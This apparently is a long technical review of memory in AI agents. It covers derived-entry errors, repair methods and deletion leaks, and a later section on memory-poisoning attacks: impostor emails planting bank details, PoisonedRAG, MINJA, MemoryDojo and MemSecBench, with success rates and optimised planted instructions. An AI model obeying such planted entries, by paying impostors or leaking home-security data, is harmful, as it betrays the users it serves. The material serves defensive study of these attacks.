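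Krishna and colleagues first gave GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and asked which of two newer papers came from an independent trial. It chose the ARISE paper in all ten calls. In five separate calls, they gave it the main report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the evidence as a whole. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration every time. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney disease treatment.

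GPT-5.5 did not have this trouble with exact repeats. In all 45 control calls, where the second document was an exact repeat or missing, it treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged. A later analysis of the same trial looks much more like new evidence because it has its own title, authors and findings. Derived entries in an agent's memory can also look like new evidence. For example, the February advice to hold a dollar balance for Halden looks nothing like the January entry it came from.

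The model may make this mistake partly because the ordinary prompt did not tell it to count trials instead of papers. On two further topics, Krishna and colleagues supplied study identifiers and told the models to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five calls to none, and it still credited papers from independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error in all five calls even with this instruction.

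The evidence is narrow because all five calls used the same documents, so they show how stable the answer is in only one case. Still, the result suggests that a developer should not rely on a model's ability to identify a shared source when asked, because the assistant's colleagues ask which currency Halden uses and don't ask which entries are copies.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured a similar gap in 13 models, using the track records of sources. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about which of two states is true. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The experimenters then swapped the records. Four of eight is no better than chance, so a reader should always side with the source that has the better record.

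| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on it. A written rule for weighing evidence narrowed this gap in an older model, Qwen3.5 27B. When the prompt already listed the relevant facts by source, adding the rule increased the swap's effect from about 25 to 64 points.

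Repetition alone had little effect on Qwen3.5 27B in these scenarios. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 6. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one changed them by 59 points. Schuster and colleagues found very different results in older Qwen models. The age of the models may be one reason. Another may be that these scenarios stated which observation each speaker was passing on, while the tables in the earlier study gave only the name of a source.

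Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found an even wider gap between how models judged an answer and whether they used it. They tested 12 models on problems where a tool or another outside source proposed an answer. In logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid in one trial adopted it in another 93% to 100% of the time. When several pieces of evidence arrived in turn, however, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

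A wrong answer was also more persuasive if the model was already likely to produce it. For example, a calculator that reports 137 instead of 127 for 4 × 28 + 15 may mislead a model that tends to make the same mistake. This could make write-back more harmful, because the model that reads an agent's notes is often the same one that wrote them.

### What newer models do when they know the origins

The newest models in these studies gave repeated reports the right weight when the prompt contained all the necessary information. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 invented cases, each with three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated how often a report was right, which reports shared a source, and how strongly those reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a probability within 0.001 of the exact answer in 2,974 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975.

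Cheaper models did worse with the same information. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction, often leaving the starting probability unchanged. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave the three reports weights of 3.4 and 5.5. Size may not explain all of this, because Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna ran with extended reasoning switched off, while the two stronger models could reason briefly.

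An agent's memory rarely includes this much information about its entries. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports only in words. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. The models could hardly have matched it more often without the exact figures, and they still gave the reports reasonable weight. Claude Opus 5.5 counted three partly dependent reports as 1.86 independent ones, where the exact value was 1.70.

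It is less clear how models of this generation would handle entries whose common origin they have to infer. The closest evidence is the medical test of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, which identified the shared trial when asked but counted it twice when not asked. Price may also matter. Running all 14,400 questions cost $80.06 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.26 with Claude Haiku 5.5, so a developer whose agent consults its memory all day has a strong reason to choose Haiku, even though it counts copies as evidence.

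## Why do conclusions drawn from an error survive its correction or deletion?

Even after an agent has removed every copy of an error, it can still act on conclusions it drew from that error. Suppose the purchasing assistant works for a British firm, and Halden's price for the summer deliveries is €20,000. In January the assistant misread the currency as dollars and stored the price as $20,000. In February it converted that price at £0.75 to the dollar and stored a budget forecast, "Halden's summer deliveries will cost £15,000." When the bookkeeper corrects the currency in April, the assistant overwrites the January entry but leaves the forecast at £15,000, although the deliveries will cost £17,000 at £0.85 to the euro.

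A colleague who asks in May what the deliveries will cost gets the old figure. Since the forecast mentions neither dollars nor euros, a search of the memory for "dollars" would not find it. The error can also spread to other notes. In March the assistant subtracted £15,000 from the firm's £18,000 for supplies and noted that the firm could afford a £2,500 printer, but only £1,000 will actually be left.

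### How much harm an old conclusion does

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, from November 2026, measures this in 50 simulated histories. In each, an assistant received 24 facts about invented companies, such as whether a port was open, and six were wrong. A model answered yes-or-no questions by applying fixed rules to the facts, stored its answers, and used some of them in later answers. Software corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

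On 462 questions that followed the corrections, accuracy was 0.907 (about 43 wrong answers) with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 0.996 (about two wrong answers) without it. Replacing the outdated conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave an accuracy of 0.991, so the extra text did not cause the errors.

The loss was larger on questions that required a chain of lookups. For example, to find the country where a player's team is based, an agent first has to find the team, and it may store that intermediate answer. In one test, a later update made the intermediate answer wrong for 38 questions. Keeping these outdated answers in memory lowered accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 0.974 to 0.763 for DeepSeek Flash. For 24 questions where the intermediate answer was still right, keeping it made almost no difference.

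In that test the updated facts were true in the real world, so the models' training favored the right answer. When the experimenters reversed this, so that training favored the outdated fact, accuracy fell from 0.946 to 0.081 for Luna and from 1.000 to 0.054 for DeepSeek. An agent that never stored its intermediate answers did about as well in these tests as one that removed the outdated ones. If a lookup is easy to repeat, an agent may be better off not storing the result.

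### Which conclusions need repair

An entry that depends on an error can still be correct. When £15,000 was set aside for Halden, the assistant might also have noted that the firm could afford an £800 printer. After the correction, the firm has £1,000 left instead of £3,000, which is still enough for the printer.

The assistant may also have made its own mistake when drawing a conclusion. The study therefore separates three properties of a stored conclusion: whether it depended on the corrected fact, whether the correction changes the right answer, and whether the stored answer is now wrong. All four entries below depended on the January entry.

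| Stored conclusion | Does the right answer change? | Is the entry now wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Halden's summer deliveries will cost £15,000" | Yes | Yes |
| "The firm can afford an £800 printer" | No | No |
| "The firm cannot afford an £800 printer" (a slip in subtraction) | No | Yes |
| "Halden's summer deliveries will cost £17,000" (the assistant used the euro rate by accident) | Yes | No |

Only entries that are now wrong need repair. With DeepSeek as the reader, a stored conclusion depended on a corrected fact in 2,630 cases, and in 682 of them, about a quarter, the conclusion was wrong after the correction. DeepSeek made no mistakes in these runs, so the right answer had changed in exactly those 682 cases. Luna made a few mistakes, and in 35 cases either the conclusion was wrong although the right answer had not changed, or the right answer had changed but the conclusion was not wrong.

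Many conclusions survived because the rules often gave more than one sufficient reason for an answer. Suppose the finance director must approve a purchase if the invoice is in dollars or the total is above £10,000. In February the assistant records that the Halden order meets both conditions, and it stores "The director must approve the Halden order." In April the record is corrected to show that the invoice is not in dollars. The total is still above £10,000, so the conclusion still holds. If the rule required both conditions, the conclusion would now be wrong.

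B alone forces the answer, whatever happens to A, so an agent can keep a shorter record of its reasons. Suppose the assistant records only a link from B to the conclusion. When the bookkeeper corrects A, no link leads from A to the conclusion, so the assistant rightly leaves the conclusion alone. If someone later cuts the order to £9,000, B becomes false, and the assistant follows the link to the conclusion. It then applies the rule again to all the current facts, finds that neither A nor B holds, and stores the opposite answer.

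The study calls a set of entries that forces a conclusion in this way a *certificate*, and proves that recording one certificate per conclusion is enough. The conclusion still follows if none of the recorded entries has changed, and if one has, its link leads the agent to the conclusion, which the agent then works out again. The proof assumes that the rules don't change, that the agent reasons correctly, and that it can look up every fact the rule needs when it reworks the conclusion, including facts to which it recorded no link.

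An assistant that records only the entries whose change would reverse a conclusion by itself can miss facts that support it. In the example, either A or B is enough to support the answer, so changing just one would not reverse it. The assistant would record no links, and the conclusion would survive even after someone corrected both facts.

The next table shows how several kinds of record performed with Luna, when the agent worked out each affected conclusion again during the run.

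| Method | Share of wrong conclusions reached | Wrong final answers per history | Conclusions worked out again per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | 0.53 | 0 |
| Follow every link | 1.00 | 0.02 | 10.8 |
| Follow links to a smallest certificate | 0.98 | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| Follow links that a language model chose | 0.97 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Follow links only from entries that could reverse the answer alone | 0.83 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
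| Follow random links, as many as the model chose | 0.64 | 0.21 | 6.6 |

The language model linked each new conclusion to the entries that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to only half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but to at least 95% of those that were wrong. The same number of random links did much worse, because they often left out part of every certificate.

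These savings depend on a conclusion having other reasons to support it, which a budget forecast lacks. The £15,000 figure is a price multiplied by an exchange rate, so changing either one changes the result. In the lookup questions too, 94% to 100% of the intermediate answers that depended on an updated fact changed with it. Choosing links also took DeepSeek about 100,000 tokens per history, while the shorter record saved only about 2,500 tokens of repair.

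If a developer can't tell which links matter, it is safer to record too many than too few. Randomly dropping 10% of the true links left 15% of the wrong conclusions unrepaired, and dropping 25% left about 40%. Adding many false links left none unrepaired, but the agent had to work out 18 conclusions per history instead of 10.

### Withdraw and rebuild

The most cautious response to a correction is to stop using everything that depended on the error. The method in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts by blocking the wrong entry and all entries derived from it, so that no search can return them. It then rebuilds some of the derived entries from the corrected fact and other valid entries, checks the results, and returns only those that pass.

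Rebuilding takes work, so MemoRepair chooses the set of entries with the highest total of

value − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. An entry can return only if any affected entries it needs also return. Take λ = 0.3, the setting in the main tests, and suppose the forecast has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, while the printer note has a value of 1 and a cost of 1. The forecast scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and would stay blocked if it were alone. The printer note scores 0.7 but needs the forecast. Together they score 0.5, so MemoRepair rebuilds both.

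The method requires a complete record of which entries influenced which, made as the entries are written. With that record, it blocks every affected entry until repair, so none can reach the reader before then. Zhao and colleagues also ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, on the same histories. Between 70% and 94% of the affected entries in those systems were still available after a source had changed. None of the six can trace which entries descend from a source, so the comparison mainly shows what happens without tracing.

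Many blocked entries are never restored. After corrections, MemoRepair rebuilt 45% of the candidates on ToolBench, a test of tool use, and 33% on MemoryArena, a test of long-term memory. Attempting every candidate would have taken more work and raised these rates only to 49% and 36%. Zhao and colleagues calculated their task scores from the number of missing and outdated entries, so the scores don't measure whether agents performed better after the repair.

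Blocking entries without rebuilding them can be worse than doing nothing. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, this raised wrong final answers with Luna from 0.53 to 0.71 per history. Most of the blocked conclusions were still correct, and later questions probably depended on them.

### Roll back and replay

A wrong entry may also have affected what the agent did. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs the steps of a failed task as well as the memory. The agent's software must log which entries and tool results each step used, and someone must already have identified the faulty entries. The method deletes those entries, uses the log to find the steps that relied on them, and repeats the steps that matter for the final answer.

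On 150 invented shopping, travel and customer-support cases, the method produced a correct answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged which steps to repair. But when the experimenters reran the last request in the successful cases with the repaired memory, 26.6% failed, including 78.1% of those with outdated entries. Repeating nearly the whole task cut the overall failure rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six.

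Part of the problem may be that the method keeps a step if at least one of its sources is unaffected, even when that source supports only part of the step. Halden's forecast rests on the price, the exchange rate and the currency, so under this rule the unaffected price would be enough to keep the £15,000 figure. In the 150 cases, the rule kept 141 of 143 possibly affected derived entries, and the method set none aside. The results are therefore better evidence about repeating a failed task than about repairing stored conclusions. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* adapted the rule to its own test, where the rule repaired nothing because every conclusion had at least one unaffected source.

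Rollback also changes only the agent's own records. If the assistant has already bought dollars for Halden's summer deliveries, deleting the purchase from its log does not return the money, so someone has to sell the dollars.

### Relabel the descendants

The assistant could also leave the text of the forecast alone and mark it as doubtful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give every entry one of four labels:

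- *active*, for entries that the agent can use normally
- *needs verification*, for entries that a replaced entry supported
- *historical only*, for decisions that relied on such doubtful entries
- *superseded*, for entries that newer evidence replaced directly.

In the Halden case, the January entry would be labeled superseded, the forecast would be labeled as needing verification, and the decision to buy the printer would be labeled historical only. For questions about the present, PACMI raises or lowers an entry's search score according to its label, from +0.12 for active entries to −0.22 for superseded ones. For questions about the past, it favors the older entries. The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, programs from the late 1970s that recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed.

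PACMI needs typed links because it treats an entry that *supports* another differently from one that a decision *used*. In the tests, people supplied these links in advance, and PACMI made three errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. When Wang and colleagues switched off the spread of labels to descendants, PACMI made 11 errors, but the difference between three and 11 could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

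Each case had only six old entries and the search returned five results, so the reader nearly always saw the new evidence, however the entries were labeled. A larger memory would be a better test. Most of the gain came from another step, which checked whether a question assumed something outdated and, if so, told the reader. Keeping the old text also helped. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while a system that rewrote outdated entries in place got only 42% right.

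None of these three methods takes an ordinary memory and works out afterwards which entries were derived from which. An assistant that stored the forecast in February without recording its sources would have to guess in April that "£15,000" came from a dollar price.

### What deletion leaves in summaries

Deleting the January entry would leave the forecast in place, just as overwriting it does. Most experiments on deletion concern privacy. Experimenters plant a secret, delete the message that disclosed it, and count how often someone can still recover it. This count doesn't measure an error's influence on answers. One successful question counts as a leak, even if the secret would never come up in ordinary use, and an error can affect answers when nobody can recover its wording, as the forecast does without mentioning dollars.

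Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of memory in *AfterDeleteBench*. A flat memory held only separate messages, while a layered memory also held a summary of them. They deleted the message that contained a secret code, then asked Qwen2.5 7B for the code. The model gave it in 68% of one set of 200 cases and 64% of another with the layered memory, but never with the flat memory. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it, so the model was not guessing.

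The two memories gave different results mostly because of how the experimenters built them. The summary was the original messages joined word for word, so it always contained the code, and the flat memory was meant to have no other copy of it. The experiment confirms that deleting a message does not delete text derived from it, but the two-thirds figure can't be assumed to hold for summaries that a model writes.

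In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models to summarise messages containing secrets, which were random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829". When they deleted only the original message, the secret was still recoverable from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same as with no deletion. Summarising again from the cleaned messages, removing the secret from the summary, or replacing the secret with a marker each reduced this to zero. A summariser can easily leave out a random string, but would be more likely to keep a supplier's currency or a forecast.

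Better models may make this worse. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B copied 14 of 35 planted secrets verbatim into derived entries. The larger Qwen2.5 7B, working on more conversations, copied 60 of 71.

An agent can also restore a deleted secret to memory if it answers a question about the secret and the software stores the answer. In 76 cases, Saleh and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B recover the deleted code from the summary, then asked for it again in a new session. The model gave the code in all 76 cases when the software had stored the recovered code, and in 64 when it had not. Two other models showed no clear difference. Not storing the recovered code therefore helps in some cases, but the code remains in the summary.

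A test can also miss a leak. Under one answer format, the scoring software recorded that Mistral 7B never recovered the secret code, although 77 of the model's 104 replies contained it. The model had put it in a field that the software did not read.

### When other entries imply the deleted fact

A model may reconstruct a fact from memory even when no remaining entry states it. In another experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the memory held the three parts of a code in separate entries, with a rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never gave the full code, though they often gave the other two parts.

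In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more natural clues. They wrote 456 secrets into long conversations about work and family, along with ordinary messages that together imply each secret. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife, but other messages show who hired the firm, who owns it, who the owner's husband is and what his job is.

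Zhang and colleagues deleted the message that stated the secret, then tested whether agents could still recover it. Agents searching their own memories answered 17% to 77% of the questions correctly, depending on the memory system and the model. The same models answered 85% to 99% correctly when they were given all the surviving related entries directly. So an agent's failure to answer is poor evidence that its memory has lost the fact, since the agent might find the right entries if the question were worded differently.

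The high figure is partly a result of the design, because the secrets had to follow from the other messages. MemCut doesn't show how many facts in real conversations can be inferred this way, but it does show how hard such facts are to delete. To repair a conclusion, an agent needs to know only one set of entries that is enough to support it, but to delete a secret, it has to remove at least one entry from every set that implies it.

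In the case of the hired firm, two messages support each of the four links, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets of messages sufficient for the conclusion. Deleting both messages for any one link breaks all 16 sets, but deleting one message from each of two links breaks neither link. The second outcome occurred when a model chose ten messages to delete from twenty search results. Ten deletions could have removed all eight relevant messages, but the search had found only two of them.

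The same thing happened across the benchmark. Breaking every set took three deletions on average and never more than five. Yet after a model had deleted ten additional messages, the readers could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from the remaining entries. Deleting all twenty search results helped only slightly more. Searching more widely helped most, because about half of the relevant messages were not among those twenty.

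This matters less for a claim that was never true than for one that is outdated. If Halden never invoiced in dollars, its real invoices will not imply that it did, and the traces of the error should mostly be entries the assistant wrote itself. But if Halden used dollars until April, the February bank transfers and old invoices still imply dollars, and they are correct records that the firm has to keep.

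### What stays in the files

Databases also keep deleted text in places that an ordinary search doesn't reach. Ameur and colleagues describe four:

- SQLite, a common database, can leave the contents of a deleted row in the file until something overwrites that space.
- Some vector indexes use *soft deletion*, which marks an embedding as deleted but leaves its numbers in the file.
- Mem0 has a history table, and the version they examined copied the old text of a deleted memory into it.
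- Backups contain whatever was in the store when someone made them.

In one test, 35 secrets were deleted in the ordinary way, but a search of the raw files found all 35 still there as text. Of these, 26 could also be identified from the soft-deleted embeddings, because the true sentence matched a stored embedding better than any of 99 false versions did.

For the purchasing assistant, such remnants have little effect on answers, because the search normally ignores them. They become a problem if someone restores a backup from March, which brings back the dollar entry and the forecast and may lose the bookkeeper's correction. The history table can help people check what the assistant's memory used to contain. If an entry contains a secret, however, every remaining copy is a risk.

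Ameur and colleagues propose to make the copies unreadable instead of finding them. Their system, Linera, encrypts each entry and calculates the key of a derived entry from the keys of its sources:

forecast key = H(currency key, price key, the forecast's own secret number)

Nobody can feasibly calculate the function H without all of its inputs, so once the system destroys its ability to produce the currency key, it can no longer produce the forecast key. The forecast and everything derived from it then become unreadable wherever they are stored, including in old backups.

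When Qwen2.5 7B wrote the memory, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Giving every entry its own independent key reduced this only to 67, because entries derived from the deleted ones were still readable. The attacker recovered none with Linera.

This protection depends on a complete list of sources, but a language model's output doesn't show which parts of the input the model used. Linera therefore counts everything in the model's input as a source for the entry it writes. When Ameur and colleagues counted only the three most similar texts, the attacker could still find the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets.

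Counting everything erases many innocent entries. If an entry has f source messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the test with Qwen2.5 7B, summaries of whole conversations had about 180 sources on average, partly because the model had also read earlier summaries. Deleting 1% of the messages made 73% of the derived entries unreadable. The score for how well the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost entries from the surviving messages.

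Writing each entry from less text avoids most of this loss. When the model extracted facts from four messages at a time, deleting 1% of the messages erased only 3.8% of the derived entries. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 1.5B, answers based on these short extracts were also better than answers based on whole-conversation summaries, even before any deletion. If the assistant had written Halden's forecast from only the price list and the exchange rate, rather than a month of conversation, it would have had far fewer reasons to erase or recalculate it.

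## How do attackers plant entries that resist correction?

Searches favour entries that resemble the question, and readers often give weight to repeated statements and confident corrections. An attacker who knows this can write a false entry with all of these traits, which an honest error would have only by chance.

### From an untrusted email to a later payment

Suppose that in June an impostor emails the purchasing assistant in Halden Paper's name and says that Halden has a new bank account. The assistant handles supplier mail on its own, so nobody else at the firm reads the message. The attack then takes four steps:

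1. The assistant reads the email in the course of its ordinary work.
2. It stores the account details as a fact about Halden.
3. Three weeks later, the bookkeeper asks it to pay an invoice, and the search returns the stored entry.
4. The assistant pays the impostor.

The bookkeeper's request is genuine, and by then the email is no longer in the model's input. If the assistant had no memory, the email could have affected only the session in which the assistant read it. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when text that a model processes contains an outsider's instructions. According to David Kasabji, a security specialist quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

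*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways outside text can become a memory entry. The text may tell the agent to remember something. The agent may have standing instructions to save anything relevant. It may also store a summary of a long session, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Only the first way requires a command in the text. When summarising, a model may take repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can get a claim into the summary by repeating it.

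Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes. On average, half of the attacks left the memory containing what the attacker wanted. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

### From flooded search results to ordinary email

The first attacks of this kind targeted document collections, not memories that agents write themselves. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts for each question they targeted, in a collection of about 2.7 million genuine ones. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and had to lead the model to the false answer when the model read nothing else. On one set of questions, the models gave the false answer 97% of the time.

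*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) points out that the search returned only five texts, so the five planted texts could take every place in the results despite being so few among 2.7 million. The high success rate therefore mainly shows that a model relies on retrieved text when nothing contradicts it.

AgentPoison, also from 2024, moved the attack to agents' memories. It planted records of invented past tasks, which the agent retrieved when a request contained a certain trigger. The attacker needed direct access to the memory. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker was an ordinary user without that access, whose requests led the agent itself to write the misleading records into a memory shared with other users. MINJA got its records stored more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time on most of its tests.

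Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that an outsider normally can't talk to someone else's personal assistant. Their attacker could only send email. In one example, a message says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the planted messages survived in memory and about 60% later affected what the agent did. The survival rate is so high partly because agents of this kind tend to store every interaction. The 60% figure is more worrying, because the attacker had no influence over the user's later requests.

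### Do correct entries protect a memory?

MINJA was originally tested mostly on memories that held few entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records, trying to make it return another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 53% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. With six correct entries already in memory, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

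The correct entries seem to have helped the two models differently. With GPT-4o mini, far fewer of the planted instructions got through. With Llama, nearly all of them still did, but the model followed the correct examples instead.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Sunil and colleagues used one patient and one question, with 50 versions of the attack. Their agent also searched by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. The planted entries had to mention a second patient's number, so they were less similar to the question than the correct entries were.

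Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested planted entries that closely matched the question. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a question set about long conversation histories, the test added three short exchanges containing a wrong answer. In one case, a user had 20 playlists and the planted entries gave the number as 15. The 360 planted entries made up 1.2% of the store and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Some of the new errors did not repeat the attacker's answer, because planted entries can also push the real evidence out of the retrieved results even when the agent does not accept them.

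Almost 99% of that store was genuine, so a large memory is no protection in itself. A planted entry about playlists competes with other entries about playlists for places in the search results, so thousands of true entries about holidays and recipes don't affect the outcome. In the hospital test, a couple of correct entries on the right patient made a difference. Similarly, Halden's real bank details would offer some protection if several well-matched entries contained them, but very little if the assistant had only one entry from two years ago.

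The memory system in Karunanidhi's test also screened every new entry for harmful content. In a separate test, the screening caught 83% of hidden instructions but none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that no screening of the text alone could do much better, because a false entry such as "15 playlists" looks exactly like a true one unless the screener already has the correct answer.

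### How a planted instruction spreads

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted instructions through longer periods of work. They added an instruction to something the agent read during its first task, such as a message or a document, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. They ran the agent on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. For the results in the last column of the table, another model first improved the planted text through repeated trials against the memory system being tested.

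| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | The same, after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Mem0 stored the instruction least often, possibly because it extracts separate facts from a session and leaves out the rest. Graphiti nearly always stored it but retrieved it much less often. In one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had kept the exact text, but its search returned facts extracted from the session that did not include the instruction. Mem0's extraction and Graphiti's search may not have been designed as defences.

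A memory that already holds many ordinary conversations makes these attacks succeed less often but does not reliably prevent them. When Yang and colleagues added about 48 earlier conversations before the attack, the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker fell for every system, to zero with Letta and to between 1.5% and 5.3% with the others. The attack still worked at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora, because each run contained many tasks and the attacker needed to succeed in only one.

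Write-back can also spread the instruction to new entries. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the planted content also retrieved at least one entry that the system had written or rewritten after the attack. The improved text raised this to 63%. If the assistant has paid three invoices into the impostor's account and logged each payment, deleting the entry that came from the email still leaves three records that suggest the account is Halden's usual one. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

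### MemSecBench: writing, using and removing a harmful entry

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence, including the attempt to repair the memory. In its example, a supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure, valid until June 30. The agent stores the payment details but leaves out the expiry date. On July 13 it follows the procedure and sends money to an account no longer in use. If the user had asked the agent on July 1 to clean up its memory, and it had removed the right entry, the payment would have gone to the correct account.

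The benchmark contains 310 cases from 48 settings in office work, daily life, and code and science. Each case has three stages. In the *write* stage, the agent encounters harmful content during a task and may store it. In the *execute* stage, a user gives it a normal task that doesn't mention the harmful content, and software checks whether a specified harm follows, such as a message to the wrong recipient. In the *forget* stage, the user asks the agent to repair its memory. The execute and forget stages start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory, so harm done in one can't affect the other.

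Chen and colleagues ran every case on 24 configurations, combining two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four kinds of memory and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). The table gives the averages. A case counts toward a figure in the execute stage only if it also completed all the steps above it.

| Stage | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent wrote to its memory | 91.1% of all cases |
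| Write | The harmful content was in the memory afterwards | 84.2% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent retrieved it in the later task | 76.1% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent let it guide its decisions | 53.7% of all cases |
| Execute | The specified harm followed | 50.3% of all cases |
| Forget | The harmful content was gone | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| Forget | All the required good entries remained | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
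| Forget | Both | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

More attacks failed between retrieval and decision than at any other single step. In 22.4% of all cases, the agent retrieved the harmful content but didn't act on it. Another 23.9% failed earlier, because the agent didn't store the content or didn't retrieve it. When an agent did base its decisions on the content, harm nearly always followed.

In one smart-home case, an attacker planted a rule that the agent may send information about the owner's cameras, locks and network to an after-sales group without asking. Chen and colleagues examined four memory configurations, which stored the rule as a line in a file, a record with an embedding, a record linked to names and topics, and a structured note. In all four, the agent later found the rule and sent the information.

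### Why repair must spare the good entries

An agent could pass the first test of the forget stage by emptying its memory. The purchasing assistant would lose the impostor's account details, but also Halden's real ones, its delivery days and the bookkeeper's correction about euros. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the firm would have succeeded.

In the most common type of failed repair, which occurred in 30.2% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed the harmful content but lost at least one good entry it needed to keep. In 6.4%, it kept the good entries but also the harmful content. By subtraction, in the remaining 7.3% it kept harmful content and lost at least one good entry.

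The test is strict because losing even one required entry counts as a failure, and because the agent received the same neutral request in every case, which didn't identify the harmful entry. A bookkeeper who says "that isn't Halden's account" gives the assistant much more information. The results are therefore more relevant to users who suspect something is wrong than to users who know what it is.

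The effect of the memory product depended on the agent program. The next table averages the published results over the three models. "Native" means the agent program's built-in file-based memory, and Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that links entries through the names and topics in them.

| Memory | Attack succeeded, OpenClaw | Attack succeeded, Hermes | Repair succeeded, OpenClaw | Repair succeeded, Hermes |
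|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 52% | 53% | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 57% | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 55% | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 48% | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM had the best repair rate with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes. Mem0 made attacks less successful with OpenClaw and slightly more successful with Hermes. Each combination needs its own test, because these figures don't show that one product is safer than another.

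Resistance to attack and ease of repair also varied separately. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, replacing the native memory with Mem0-Graph reduced successful attacks by 16.1 percentage points and left the repair rate almost unchanged. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing it with A-MEM raised the repair rate by 41.3 points but reduced successful attacks by less than three points. These were the largest differences from the native memory. Differences of a few points may mean little, because each configuration ran each case once and a model judged most of the results. The model's verdicts matched those of two human reviewers about 91% of the time.

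### Cleaning a store by source or by content

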